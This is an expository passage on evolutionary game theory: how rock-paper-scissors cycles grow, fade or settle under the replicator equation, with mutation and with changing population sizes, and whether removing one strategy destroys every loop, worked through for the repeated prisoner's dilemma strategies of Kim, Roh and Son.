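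The stays lengthen in a regular way. While the population is near the all-rock corner for a time $T_R$, scissors shrink at the rate $a_S$. At the next corner, all paper, scissors have to make up that decline, and they grow at the rate $b_S$. The stay there must therefore last about

$$T_P = \frac{a_S}{b_S}\,T_R.$$

With losses of 2 and gains of 1, each stay near a corner is twice as long as the one before, so each visit to the same corner is eight times as long as the last. In general, the time spent near a given corner grows by the factor $\rho$ on every circuit. For example, stays of 10, 20 and 40 time units near rock, paper and scissors are followed by 80 near rock. During those 80 units the share of scissors falls by a factor of about $10^{69}$. Scissors can recover from such a drop in the equation, but not in a real population.

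The factor of 3.4 near the centre measures how much the turns grow in size, while this factor of eight measures how much the stays grow in length. Near the centre, the turns all take about the same time. Near the boundary, their size can hardly grow any more, since each strategy already swings between almost none and almost all of the population.

The long stays also make it hard to predict which strategy will be dominant at a late date because, as Gaunersdorfer points out, two populations with nearly the same shares may leave a corner at very different times and drift far out of step. The order in which the strategies become dominant is still certain.

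Topaz applies this case to politics. The strategies are defending democratic institutions, disrupting them, and a third response that penalizes defenders for confronting disruptors but does not punish the disruptors. Defenders beat disruptors, disruptors beat the third response, and the third response beats defenders. If the losses have the larger product, disruption repeatedly becomes rare and then widespread again, and each period in which it dominates lasts longer than the last. The third response can therefore keep disruption going, even though defenders alone would eliminate it. This could follow from such a loop, but it is not evidence that politics works this way, because nobody has measured the six rates and the evidence that the public dislikes confrontation mostly concerns tactics such as incivility and violence.

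### Why three strategies never have a limit cycle

A limit cycle would require swings that grow when they are small and shrink when they are large. Hofbauer and Sigmund attribute the result that three strategies cannot have one to a paper that Josef Hofbauer published in 1981. The proof turns the three shares into two ratios, $u = x_P/x_R$ and $v = x_S/x_R$. The growth rate of a ratio is the difference between the two payoffs. Apart from a change in the speed of time, which alters no path, the equations become

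$$\begin{aligned}
\dot u &= u\,\big[\,b_P + a_R\,u - (a_P+b_R)\,v\,\big]\\
\dot v &= v\,\big[-a_S + (a_R+b_S)\,u - b_R\,v\,\big]
\end{aligned}$$

Ecologists have long used equations of this form, called Lotka–Volterra equations, to model pairs of species. Here paper behaves like prey that increases when left alone, and scissors behave like a predator that dies out without prey.

Now draw a patch on the plane of $u$ and $v$, and let every point in it move as the equations dictate. The patch drifts and changes shape. Measure its area so that some parts of the plane count for more than others, with the weight

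$$u^{-1-b_Rb_S/N}\;v^{-1-a_Ra_P/N}, \qquad N = a_Pa_R + a_Pb_S + b_Rb_S.$$

($N$ is the number that belongs to rock in the proportions at the coexistence point.) With this weight, working out the change in area makes every term that contains $u$ or $v$ cancel. The weighted area of any patch grows at the same constant rate,

$$\frac{a_R\,a_P\,a_S - b_R\,b_P\,b_S}{N}.$$

A closed cycle can exist only if the two products are equal. No path can cross a closed cycle, so the points inside it stay inside, and the weighted area of the patch they form stays constant. But if the two products differ, the rate above is not zero, and the weighted area of every patch must grow or shrink. This argument is an application of Dulac's criterion.

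When the products are equal, closed cycles fill the whole triangle, so none of them is a limit cycle, even if the six rates differ. The products are equal exactly when one can multiply each column of the payoff table by some positive number so that every winner gains what the loser loses. The game is then equivalent to a zero-sum game, and it has a conserved quantity much like the product of the shares.

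The Poincaré-Bendixson theorem says that a path on a flat surface, if it stays in a bounded region with finitely many rest points, must approach a rest point, a closed cycle, or a closed chain of rest points joined by paths. There are no closed cycles here when the products of the gains and losses differ. If the losses have the larger product, the coexistence point repels the population, and near each corner the population moves on toward the next. It must therefore approach the closed chain, which is the boundary cycle. If the gains have the larger product, the boundary repels the population, and it ends up at the coexistence point. The argument fails with four strategies because paths in a solid can pass over and under one another.

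### What the shares average out to

Long-run average shares can hide oscillation, because the averages over a closed cycle equal the coexistence point exactly, however wide the swings. Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of a strategy's share changes at a rate equal to that strategy's payoff minus the population's average payoff. Over a full cycle the logarithm returns to its starting value, so these differences add up to zero, and all three strategies have the same average payoff. Because a payoff is a weighted sum of shares, its average over the cycle equals the payoff against the average shares. All three strategies therefore earn the same against the average shares, which is true only at the coexistence point.

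In the ordinary game, each strategy's long-run average share is one third, whether the population swings widely or stays at equal thirds. Long-run averages therefore can't show whether a population oscillates.

The argument breaks down as the population approaches the boundary cycle. The smallest share gets smaller on every circuit, and its logarithm falls in proportion to the time elapsed instead of returning to earlier values, so the leftover term does not fade. With gains of 1 and losses of 2, each stay near a strategy lasts twice as long as the one before. By the end of a long stay near rock, that stay makes up about half of all the time so far, and earlier visits bring rock's total to about 57%. Scissors, which dominated just before rock, has 29%, and paper has 14%. Paper dominates next, and by the end of its stay it has 57% and rock has 29%. Each strategy's average keeps moving between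 14% and 57%, however long the record.

Gaunersdorfer proved that this holds for growing swings in general. While the population stays near one corner, the average moves in a straight line towards that corner, then turns towards the next. In the long run the average traces a smaller triangle inside the triangle of shares. Zeeman seems to have been the first to notice this, though he did not publish it.

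The size of the inner triangle depends on $\rho$. With gains of 1 and losses of 1.1, each stay is 10% longer than the last, and the averages move only between about 30% and 37%. As the products approach equality, the inner triangle shrinks to the coexistence point. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995), in *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*, compared the averages with the paths of a population under another learning rule, in which members switch to whatever strategy is currently best. When the losses are too large for the population to settle at a fixed mixture, its shares end up going round the same triangle that the averages trace under the replicator equation.

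### Populations that change in size

Shares hide how many individuals there are. Plants, lizards and bacteria can become scarcer or more abundant overall, and a species that loses a contest may leave behind an empty space instead of a copy of the winner. The classic model for this case is older than the replicator equation. In 1975 May and Leonard studied three competing species in which each holds back the others to different degrees. If $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are the densities, the first species follows

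$$\dot y_1 = y_1\,(1 - y_1 - \alpha\,y_2 - \beta\,y_3),$$

and the other two follow the same rule with the numbers moved round. Alone, each species grows to a density of 1. The coefficient $\alpha$ is the harm that a species suffers from the one that beats it, relative to the harm it does itself, and $\beta$ is the harm it suffers from the one it beats. When $\alpha$ is above 1 and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, the species form a loop. (Setting $\beta$ to zero gives the ring of three that Murdie and colleagues studied.)

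The gain and loss rates can be read off directly. When species 1 is alone at a density of 1, the species that beats it grows at the rate $1-\beta$, and the species that it beats shrinks at the rate $\alpha-1$. All three corners are alike, so the product test reduces to comparing these two numbers:

- If $\alpha+\beta$ is below 2, the swings fade and each species settles at a density of $1/(1+\alpha+\beta)$.
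- If $\alpha+\beta$ is exactly 2, the species circle for ever.
- If $\alpha+\beta$ is above 2, the swings grow towards a boundary cycle, with each species in turn making up almost the whole community for longer and longer.

With $\alpha = 1.5$, for example, the populations settle into a fixed mixture when $\beta$ is 0.3 and swing more and more widely when $\beta$ is 0.7. In the second case the gain rate is 0.3 and the loss rate is 0.5, so each stay lasts about 1.7 times as long as the one before, and each stay near the same species lasts about 4.6 times as long as the last one there. In the ring of three, $\beta$ is zero, so the boundary cycle occurs when $\alpha$ exceeds 2.

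For $\alpha+\beta=2$, the periodic solutions are not true limit cycles, although the abstract of the 1975 paper uses the phrase "periodic limit cycle solutions". After a disturbance, the total density $n$ returns to 1 because it follows $\dot n = n(1-n)$, but the shares do not return to their earlier cycle.

If a species' payoff against another is defined as minus the harm the other does to it, the shares follow exactly the path that the replicator equation gives. The ratio of two densities changes at a rate equal to the difference between the two payoffs, multiplied by the total density, so the total affects only how fast the shares move along that path. Everything proved above about fading, constant and growing swings, and about the absence of limit cycles, therefore carries over. Hofbauer and Sigmund state the general rule, which holds for any number of species as long as all have the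 same basic growth rate.

The model also shows why it matters how a winner benefits. Szolnoki and colleagues describe a population of fixed sites in which the winner of a contest either takes over the loser's site at once, with rate $z$, or only kills the loser and leaves the site empty, with rate $p$. Individuals of any strategy can reproduce into empty sites. When one strategy fills every site, the strategy that beats it can grow only by taking over sites, so its gain rate is $z$. The strategy that it beats suffers from both kinds of defeat, so its loss rate is $z+p$. If there is any killing at all, the losses exceed the gains and the swings grow. If winners always replace losers, the two rates are equal and the swings keep their size. A toxin that clears ground which anyone can then occupy is thus a worse basis for lasting coexistence than direct takeover, at least when the population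 is well mixed. (With regular mutation between the strategies, the same model can have a limit cycle.)

Real species will rarely share one $\alpha$ and one $\beta$. Hofbauer and Sigmund (1989), in *On the stabilizing effect of predators and competitors on ecological communities*, gave each species its own pair of coefficients and its own basic growth rate. The boundary cycle attracts nearby communities if the product of the three values of $\alpha-1$ exceeds the product of the three values of $1-\beta$, and repels them if it is smaller. The growth rates do not affect this condition, because each speeds up one gain and one loss.

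When species differ in their basic growth rates, their shares no longer follow a replicator equation of their own, so the proof that excludes limit cycles does not apply. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that in such communities the family of closed cycles can break up into several separate limit cycles. A loop of three species can therefore have a true limit cycle, but only if the species differ in their basic growth rates, which cannot be inferred from who beats whom.

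## Can removing one strategy destroy every loop?

Removing one strategy destroys every loop only if every loop passes through that strategy. Rock-paper-scissors has a single loop, so removing any strategy destroys it. Larger games usually have several loops, and some survive the removal. The removal can still change the population a great deal, because it often drives a second strategy extinct, and because a loop can remain in the diagram even though its strategies die out.

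### Small games

If rock disappears from rock-paper-scissors, scissors beat paper and take over. Levine gives this example in UC Santa Barbara's account of his work with Allesina. Whichever strategy disappears, the one it used to beat wins.

Removing a strategy can destroy every loop even if that strategy was rare. Suppose rock gains 1 from beating scissors and paper gains 1 from beating rock, but scissors gain only 0.1 from beating paper. At the coexistence point, rock then has a share of less than 5%, while paper and scissors have about 48% each. Without rock, scissors still drive out paper, though this takes ten times as long as it would if they gained 1 from beating it. Allesina says of rare species in nature that, if they close the loop, "they are the only ones keeping the system from collapsing".

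If every pair of strategies has a winner, and the loser loses what the winner gains, then the number of strategies that coexist is odd. Removing one of them leaves an even number, so at least one more must die out. In rock-paper-scissors, the count falls from three to one.

Rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock has five loops of three gestures, and *Stability of cycles in a game of Rock-Scissors-Paper-Lizard-Spock* (Castro, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) also lists five loops of four gestures and two of all five. Removing Spock leaves three of these twelve loops: rock-scissors-paper, rock-lizard-paper, and a loop of four in which rock beats scissors, scissors beat lizard, lizard beats paper and paper beats rock.

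Lizard dies out nevertheless. Without Spock, scissors and lizard have the same results against the other two gestures, since both beat paper and lose to rock. The only difference between them is that scissors beat lizard. If every win is worth 1, scissors therefore always earn more than lizard, and the replicator equation gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x_S}{x_L} = x_S + x_L,$$

where $x_S$ and $x_L$ are the shares of scissors and lizard. The right-hand side is positive, so lizard becomes rarer relative to scissors at every moment, whatever the other shares are doing.

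Scissors gain what lizard loses to them, so their combined share changes exactly as the share of scissors does in the ordinary three-gesture game, averaging one third over each cycle. The ratio of scissors to lizard grows about 38-fold over a small cycle, which takes 10.9 units of time, and more over wider cycles, which take longer.

A population split equally among the five gestures is at rest. If Spock suddenly vanishes, each of the other four has a quarter of the population, so scissors and lizard together have half. That combined share and the shares of rock and paper then oscillate forever, as in the ordinary game. Removing Spock also causes lizard to die out, so the population loses two strategies and starts to oscillate. The diagram looks the same from each gesture, so removing any other one has the same effect.

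*Nash Equilibria of Rock Paper Scissors Variants* (Thananopavarn, 2024) gives a general test for such losses. One strategy dominates another if it beats that strategy and everything that strategy beats. A dominated strategy has no share in the equilibrium. The paper's example is rock-paper-scissors with two kinds of scissors, one of which beats the other. This is the game without Spock under different names.

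With wins of unequal size, lizard can survive, but then scissors die out. Suppose lizard gains $w$ from paper, paper loses $w$, and every other win is still worth 1. Against equal thirds of rock, paper and scissors, lizard averages $(w-2)/3$, so it enters once $w$ is above 2. Scissors then average less than zero against the mixture of rock, paper and lizard, so they disappear. Three gestures are left whether lizard or scissors die out.

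Castro, Ferreira and Labouriau (2023), in *Stability of cycles and survival in a Jungle Game with four species*, proved a similar result for competing species whose total numbers can change and whose losses need not equal the winners' gains. They assumed that every loss rate exceeds every gain rate, that scissors grow faster among paper than lizard does, and that two further inequalities hold among the rates. Under these assumptions, the species in lizard's position dies out from almost every starting point near the boundary, and the other three approach the boundary cycle. In one simulation, that species disappeared even though it started with a density of 1 and the others with 0.1.

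Castro and colleagues also read the result in reverse, as a newcomer invading a loop of three species. If the newcomer beats only one of the three, it dies out. If it beats two, it replaces whichever of those two loses to the third.

Removing a strategy can also leave a loop intact but drive all its members extinct. Suppose we replace rock in the ordinary game with three kinds of rock that form their own loop. All five strategies coexist. If paper disappears, the rocks drive out scissors and continue to cycle among themselves. But if scissors disappear, the loop of rocks remains in the diagram, while paper now beats every other strategy and becomes the only survivor.

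Removing an arrow instead of a strategy can also make a strategy die out. *GPU Acceleration for Faster Evolutionary Spatial Cyclic Game Systems* (2025) describes simulations of the five gestures on a grid in which rock no longer beats scissors. Paper died out within 200 to 600 rounds, even though its own matchups had not changed. The remaining four gestures formed two overlapping loops, rock-lizard-Spock and scissors-lizard-Spock, and by about round 10,000 rock had either spread or vanished.

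In a well-mixed population, one can calculate why paper dies out first. Once rock and scissors are neutral toward each other, they differ only in how they fare against paper, which beats rock and loses to scissors. The logarithm of the ratio of rock to scissors therefore falls at a rate equal to twice paper's share of the population. Scissors soon outnumber rock, and from then on paper loses more often than it wins, so it dies out.

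### When one strategy closes every loop

In a full tournament, removing a strategy destroys every loop exactly when the remaining strategies can be ranked so that each beats all those below it. Every loop in the original tournament then passes through the removed strategy.

Each loop of three consists of Z, a strategy that Z beats, and a lower-ranked strategy that beats Z. With $n$ strategies there are at most $(n-1)^2/4$ such loops (rounded down), a maximum reached when Z beats the top half of the ranking and loses to the bottom half.

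With five strategies that makes four loops, one fewer than in rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, so the number of loops is a poor guide to whether removing one strategy destroys them all. Suppose the other four strategies rank from 1 down to 4, each beating those below it, and Z beats 1 and 2 but loses to 3 and 4. If all wins are worth the same, strategies 2 and 4 die out, because 1 dominates 2 and 3 dominates 4. Z, 1 and 3 survive as a loop. Without Z, strategy 1 beats everything and takes over.

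### Twenty-five strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In *Network Structures between Strategies in Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma Games*, the physicists Young Jin Kim, Myungkyoon Roh and Seung-Woo Son conclude that removing one strategy, which they number 5, makes all the loops in their game collapse.

In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Both earn 3 if both cooperate, and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. In a single round, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

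Kim, Roh and Son considered players who remember only the last round. Such a player's strategy consists of a first move and a reply to each of four situations: both cooperated (CC), the player cooperated and the opponent defected (CD), the reverse (DC), and both defected (DD). Five choices with two options each give $2^5 = 32$ strategies. Baek and Kim (2008), in *Intelligent tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma game*, write each strategy as five letters, with the first move before a bar and the four replies after it, in that order. Tit for tat is C|CDCD, because it starts with C and then copies the opponent's last move. The five places have the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and a strategy's number is the sum of the values where it has a C, so tit for tat is 1 + 2 + 8 = 11. Strategy 5 is C|DCDD.

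Seven of the 32 strategies duplicate others. Strategies 0, 2, 4 and 6 all defect in every round, because a player who starts with D and replies D to both DC and DD never reaches a situation in which the other two letters matter. Four strategies likewise always cooperate, and two alternate between C and D whatever the opponent does. Keeping one of each leaves 25. (If players sometimes made mistakes, the unused letters would matter and the duplicates would differ.)

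Two players with this short memory must return to an earlier situation within four rounds, so every match ends in a repeating pattern. Kim, Roh and Son dropped the first 24 rounds, averaged the payoffs over the next 24, and applied the replicator equation to each pair. In a follow-up, *Dynamic Motifs of Strategies in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Kim, Roh and colleagues (2014) counted the outcomes of the 300 pairs. One strategy beats the other in 189 pairs, the two coexist in 40, the starting shares decide the outcome in 3, and the strategies are neutral in 68. Only 4 of the 2,300 possible triples (0.2%) form a loop, compared with 25% if the winner of each pair were chosen at random. All four contain strategy 5.

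### Where a population of all 25 settles

When Kim, Roh and Son started with all 25 strategies equally common, the shares moved smoothly to a fixed mixture:

| Strategy | Number | Final share |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger (cooperates until the opponent defects once, then always defects) | 3 | 65.5% |
| Tit for tat | 11 | 14.9% |
| Pavlov (repeats its move after earning 5 or 3, changes it after 1 or 0) | 19 | 11.5% |
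| Punisher (defects only after cooperating with a defector) | 27 | 7.5% |
| All C (always cooperates) | 31 | 0.6% |

Baek and Kim call these five strategies nice. They begin with C and reply C to CC, so none is ever the first to defect, and any two of them cooperate in every round and earn 3 each. With only these five left in the population, all earn the same payoff, so their shares stay constant under the replicator equation. Grim trigger's large share therefore comes from its success against strategies that have since died out, not from any advantage over the other four.

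A different history would leave a different mixture of the same strategies. Mistakes would also disturb the mixture, because the nice strategies respond differently to a defection. Two tit-for-tat players who start retaliating continue until another mistake, while two Pavlov players return to cooperation by themselves. When Baek and Kim simulated players who misremembered about one move in a hundred, Pavlov often took over. Rare mutation can also reintroduce All D, which always defects, and start a loop of All C, All D and tit for tat.

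### The four loops of three

The loops do not depend on the outcome of that simulation, and readers can check them by playing out the rules by hand. The calculations below do this for the strategies that matter, using the same payoffs and the long-run average in each match.

| Number | How it plays |
|---|---|
| 5 | Cooperates until its opponent first cooperates, then always defects |
| 17 | Cooperates first, and later only after both players defected |
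| 18 | Defects first, then plays like Pavlov |
| 21 | Cooperates first, then plays the opposite of its opponent's last move |
| 22 | Defects until its opponent also defects, then always cooperates |
| 24 | Alternates, starting with a defection |
| 28 | Defects first, and later only after both players cooperated |

When strategy 5 meets strategy 17, both cooperate in the first round, and strategy 5 defects from then on. Strategy 17 then alternates between defecting and cooperating, so it earns 1 and 0 in turn, an average of 0.5, while strategy 5 averages 3. When strategy 17 meets strategy 22, strategy 17 cooperates and strategy 22 defects in the first round. Both defect in the second and cooperate in the third. After that, strategy 17 always defects and strategy 22 always cooperates, so strategy 17 earns 5 per round and strategy 22 earns nothing. When strategy 22 meets strategy 5, strategy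 22 defects and strategy 5 cooperates in every round, because neither makes the move that would change the other's behaviour.

The diagonal of the payoff table gives what each strategy earns against itself:

| | meets 5 | meets 17 | meets 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 earns | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 earns | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 22 earns | 5 | 0 | 3 |

Strategy 5 beats 17, because a rare 5 among 17s earns 3 while the 17s earn 2, and a rare 17 among 5s earns 0.5 while the 5s earn 1. Likewise, 17 beats 22 and 22 beats 5. The gain rates are 1, 2 and 4, and the loss rates are 0.5, 2 and 3. The product of the gains, 8, is larger than the product of the losses, 3, so by the product test the swings fade. The population settles at about 31% strategy 5, 55% strategy 17 and 14% strategy 22. Near that point, one cycle takes 6.5 units of time, and the swings shrink to about two-thirds of their size each cycle, or about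 an eighth after five cycles.

Replacing 22 with 18 gives the opposite result, although the two strategies earn the same against strategy 5 and against themselves. They differ against 17. Strategies 17 and 18 settle into repeating three rounds: both defect, then both cooperate, then only 17 defects. Strategy 17 averages 3 and 18 averages 4/3. But 18s also earn 3 among themselves, so a rare 17 has no advantage over them. Although 17 still beats 18, its gain rate when rare is zero. This makes the product of the gain rates zero, and the swings grow.

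The same calculation applies to all four three-strategy loops. In each row, the first strategy beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

| Loop | Product of gain rates | Product of loss rates | Coexistence shares | Each turn compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 17, 22 | 1 × 2 × 4 = 8 | 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3 | 31%, 55%, 14% | 0.66 times as large |
| 5, 24, 22 | 1 × 1 × 4 = 4 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.75 | 12%, 69%, 19% | 0.52 times as large |
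| 5, 28, 22 | 3 × 1 × 4 = 12 | 1 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 13%, 48%, 39% | 0.42 times as large |
| 5, 17, 18 | 1 × 0 × 4 = 0 | 0.5 × ⅔ × 3 = 1 | 10%, 66%, 24% | 1.32 times as large |

Kim and colleagues simulated two of these loops, and their results agree with the table. Strategies 5, 28 and 22 settled at the shares given above from three different starting points, each with one strategy at 98%. The shares of strategies 5, 17 and 18 started at 11%, 66% and 23% and spiralled outwards, with each turn taking longer than the last.

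Kim, Roh and Son had suggested that the loops could make the population oscillate from a suitable start. They do, but the oscillation never lasts when the population size is constant. In three of the loops it dies away within a few turns. In the fourth it widens towards the boundary cycle, and a real population would soon lose a strategy.

### A loop without strategy 5

All four three-strategy loops contain strategy 5, so removing it destroys them all. Three of them also contain strategy 22, so removing that strategy instead would leave only the loop of 5, 17 and 18.

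Whether any longer loop survives without strategy 5 depends on whether tied wins count. If they do not, the 25 strategies have only four loops. Three are the first three in the table, and in the fourth, 5 beats 17, 17 beats 28, 28 beats 22 and 22 beats 5. All four include 22 beating 5, so removing either strategy, or reversing the result of that match, destroys every loop.

But Kim, Roh and Son did count tied wins. Their example of one strategy overwhelming another, tit for tat invading All D, is a tied win. Tit for tat cooperates once and then defects, so in the long run it earns 1 against All D, the same as All D earns against itself. The loop of strategies 5, 17 and 18 also needs a tied win.

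With tied wins included, the following four matches form a loop that does not involve strategy 5:

| Match | Winner earns | Loser earns | Gain rate | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 beats 21 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 21 beats 19 (Pavlov) | 3 | 1.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 19 beats 24 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 24 beats 22 | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Pavlov beats 24 although both earn the same when they meet. Pavlov players earn 3 with one another, while 24s earn only 2 with one another, so a rare Pavlov player earns more than the 24s around it, and a rare 24 earns less than the Pavlov players around it.

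Swapping strategies in this loop gives five more like it. Punisher can replace Pavlov, and so can strategy 26, which plays like Punisher after a first defection. Strategy 28 can replace 24. All six loops have four strategies and leave out strategy 5. None contains a loop of three, because strategies opposite each other in the loop are neutral toward each other.

The count in the follow-up paper is also evidence of these longer loops. Kim and colleagues found a block of 10 strategies connected by chains of wins in both directions, with 6 stronger strategies above it and 9 weaker ones below. The four loops of three involve only six strategies (5, 17, 18, 22, 24 and 28), so the other four in the block must lie on longer loops. Playing out the matches shows that these are 19, 21, 26 and 27. The calculation matches the published numbers when tied wins are included, but without them the block would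 have only five members.

The claim about strategy 5 is therefore right for loops of three but wrong for loops in general. Removing any other single strategy would also fail to destroy every loop, because the loop of 5, 17 and 18 and the loop of 22, 21, 19 and 24 share no strategy. Destroying every loop takes two removals, such as 5 and 22 or 5 and 21.

### What the surviving loop does to the shares

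The loop of 22, 21, 19 and 24 does not keep a population oscillating. The argument resembles the one for a ring of four. Add up the logarithms of the shares with weights of 0.25 for strategy 22, 0.75 for 19 and −1 for 21. Under the replicator equation the total changes at the rate

$$3x_{22} + 0.25\,x_{21} + 0.0625\,x_{24},$$

which is positive in every mixture. The total cannot rise for ever unless the share of 21 falls to zero, because the logarithms of the other two shares are never above zero. So 21 dies out. After that nothing beats Pavlov, which drives out 24, and Pavlov and 22 remain. They cooperate with each other in every round and earn 3.

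Pavlov must have at least four-sevenths of the final population. If 22 had more than three-sevenths, 24 could enter and would reduce 22's share again. In the rings of four that Murdie and colleagues studied, either neutral pair could win, depending on the starting densities. Here only one pair can win, because 22 or 19 can enter any mixture of 21 and 24.

Removing strategy 5 from the full set would therefore leave loops in the diagram but no lasting oscillation. Keeping it did not produce lasting oscillation either, for a reason other than the loops.

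### Strategies that beat the whole loop

All D beats all ten strategies that lie on loops. Six of these wins are strict. In the other four, against 18, 19, 26 and 27, the payoffs tie. These strategies alternate between cooperating and defecting against All D, so All D earns 3 against them, the same as they earn among themselves.

At the coexistence point of 5, 17 and 22, all three strategies earn 1.96, while a rare All D player would earn 3.90 and a rare grim trigger player 2.67. The three can therefore settle into a mixture only if the starting population contains neither All D nor grim trigger. The suitable starting shares that Kim, Roh and Son mention are mainly those that leave out the other 22 strategies.

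Strategy 5 also does poorly once the strategies it exploits are gone. It earns the full 5 per round against All C and a few other strategies that keep cooperating while it defects, but All C is among the lowest earners and so shrinks fast at the start. Strategy 5 earns nothing against All D, which grows at first. In the round-robin that Baek and Kim calculated for all 32 strategies, strategy 5 averaged 2.25, the same as the whole field, while All D and grim trigger averaged 3.00 and All C averaged 1.50.

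This probably explains why strategy 5 declined so quickly in the simulation. It could not have come back later, because it would earn only about 1.4 per round against the final mixture of the five nice strategies, while everyone else earns 3. The loops through strategy 5 need it to stay in the population, but it dies out on its own when all 25 strategies are present.

The order in which strategies disappear matters for the same reason. To search the 262,144 strategies that remember two rounds, Baek and Kim repeatedly deleted the lowest earner and recalculated everyone's payoffs. They point out that this rules out much of the cyclic behaviour that the replicator equation allows, since a deleted strategy cannot return. In a loop, the strategy that earns least now may be the next to grow. For example, with 10% rock, 20% paper and 70% scissors, paper earns the least. Deleting it would let rock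 take over, whereas under the replicator equation paper would recover once rock became common.

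## What can turn the swings into a steady rhythm or a settled mixture?

Under the replicator equation, swings that grow keep growing because a strategy gains new followers only through its existing ones, so a rare strategy recovers slowly. Mutation gives rare strategies another source of followers, and several other changes to the assumptions can also stop the growth. The populations below are still very large and well-mixed. Most examples use either the ordinary game, with gains and losses of 1, whose swings stay the same size, or the game with gains of 1 and losses of 2, whose swings grow.

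### Mutation

Suppose that individuals occasionally change strategy at random, whatever the new one pays. If each strategy turns into each of the other two at a rate $\mu$, strategy $i$ receives $\mu(1-x_i)$ from the others and loses $2\mu x_i$ to them. Adding both terms gives the replicator-mutator equation:

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i(\pi_i - \bar\pi) + \mu(1 - 3x_i)$$

Mobilia (2009), in *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations*, worked out what follows when all gains equal $b$ and all losses equal $a$. The new term pulls every share towards one third. Near equal thirds, swings grow at the rate $(a-b)/6$ without mutation, and mutation subtracts $3\mu$. The coexistence point therefore repels the population only if

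$$\mu < \frac{a-b}{18}.$$

With gains of 1 and losses of 2, the critical mutation rate is 1/18, or about 0.056. Above it, the swings fade and the population settles at equal thirds. In the ordinary game the critical rate is zero, so any mutation makes the swings fade. At $\mu = 0.01$, for example, each cycle is about 28% smaller than the last.

Below the critical mutation rate, the swings grow at first but cannot reach the boundary. Near the all-rock corner, scissors shrink at rate 2 while mutation keeps adding more, so their share cannot fall much below $\mu/2$, or about 0.05% if $\mu$ is 0.001. Scissors recover from that floor in six or seven units of time, however long the population has stayed near rock, so the stays near each corner stop doubling in length. The population moves away from both the coexistence point and the boundary, so by the Poincaré-Bendixson theorem it must approach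 a closed cycle between them. EvoLudo's *Rock-Paper-Scissors*, an interactive simulation, gives the same explanation.

The earlier proof that three strategies have no limit cycle used weighted areas, and it shows what mutation changes. If one weights each part of the triangle by 1 divided by the product of the three shares, the area of a small patch grows at the rate

$$(a-b)(x_Rx_P+x_Px_S+x_Sx_R) + 3\mu - \mu\left(\frac1{x_R}+\frac1{x_P}+\frac1{x_S}\right).$$

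When losses exceed gains and $\mu$ is zero, this quantity is positive everywhere inside the triangle, which rules out a closed cycle. With a little mutation, it is positive near the centre and negative near the edges, so growth and shrinkage can balance and a closed cycle is no longer ruled out. At or above the critical mutation rate, it is negative everywhere except possibly at the centre, so closed cycles are again impossible and every population settles.

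Mobilia's example has gains of 1 and losses of 1.225, which puts the critical mutation rate $\mu_c$ at 0.0125. The swings fade at $\mu = 0.02$. At 0.01 they have a steady size and a period of about 10, and at 0.001 each strategy swings between almost none and almost all of the population. Just below $\mu_c$, each share moves about $47\sqrt{1-\mu/\mu_c}$ percentage points either side of one third, so the swings grow continuously from zero as mutation drops below the critical rate. At 90% of that rate, they reach about 15 points in each direction.

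Mutation may run in only some directions. Toupo and Strogatz (2015), in *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations*, found that if the pattern of mutation leaves equal thirds at rest, the critical rate is $(a-b)/(3m)$, where $m$ is the number of directed mutation paths. With all six possible paths, the denominator is the 18 above. If rock alone mutates, and only into paper, the critical rate for losses of 2 and gains of 1 is about 0.28. The rate is the same if only paper mutates, and only into rock, although the coexistence points differ. Toupo and Strogatz could not explain why the rates match. The two directions differ at higher rates. Above about 0.66, paper turns into rock so fast that scissors die out, leaving rock and paper to coexist. Toupo and Strogatz proved that a limit cycle can arise from an arbitrarily small mutation rate and an arbitrarily small excess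 of losses over gains, but only for single paths and for patterns that keep equal thirds at rest. They left open whether this holds for every pattern.

The same happens in populations with empty sites. If winners kill losers at rate $p$ and individuals reproduce into empty sites at rate $q$, Szolnoki and colleagues give a critical mutation rate of $pq/(6(p+3q))$, which is 1/24 when both rates are 1. The rate at which winners directly replace losers does not affect the critical rate.

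These results assume that adults mutate. If mutation happens only at birth, the number of births matters, so adding a constant to every payoff can change the dynamics. Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023), in *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, considered offspring that differ from their parent with probability $q$. With a gain of 1 for a win, a loss of 2 for a defeat, and a constant of 3 added to every payoff, the population settles if $q$ is above 0.039 and has a limit cycle if $q$ is below that. Adding 2 instead raises the threshold to 0.061, because fewer births produce fewer mutants.

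Random variation in payoffs can also produce a limit cycle. *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (2025) studied variation proportional to the size of each payoff. This variation doesn't change the stability test at the coexistence point, so that point still repels the population when losses exceed gains. But the swings now stop growing at a fixed size, at least when losses are only slightly larger than gains.

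### Mistakes in carrying out a strategy

Unlike a mutation, a mistake leaves an individual's strategy unchanged and affects only what it does in one encounter. *Mistakes can stabilise the dynamics of rock-paper-scissors games* (Kleshnina, Streipert and colleagues, 2021) models individuals that carry out their strategy with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise act according to a fixed distribution of errors.

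If the errors are completely random and the game treats all three strategies alike, they only slow the population down. Every gain and loss shrinks by the factor $\lambda^2$, so the ratio of losses to gains stays the same. At $\lambda = 0.9$, the population follows the same paths at 81% of its original speed.

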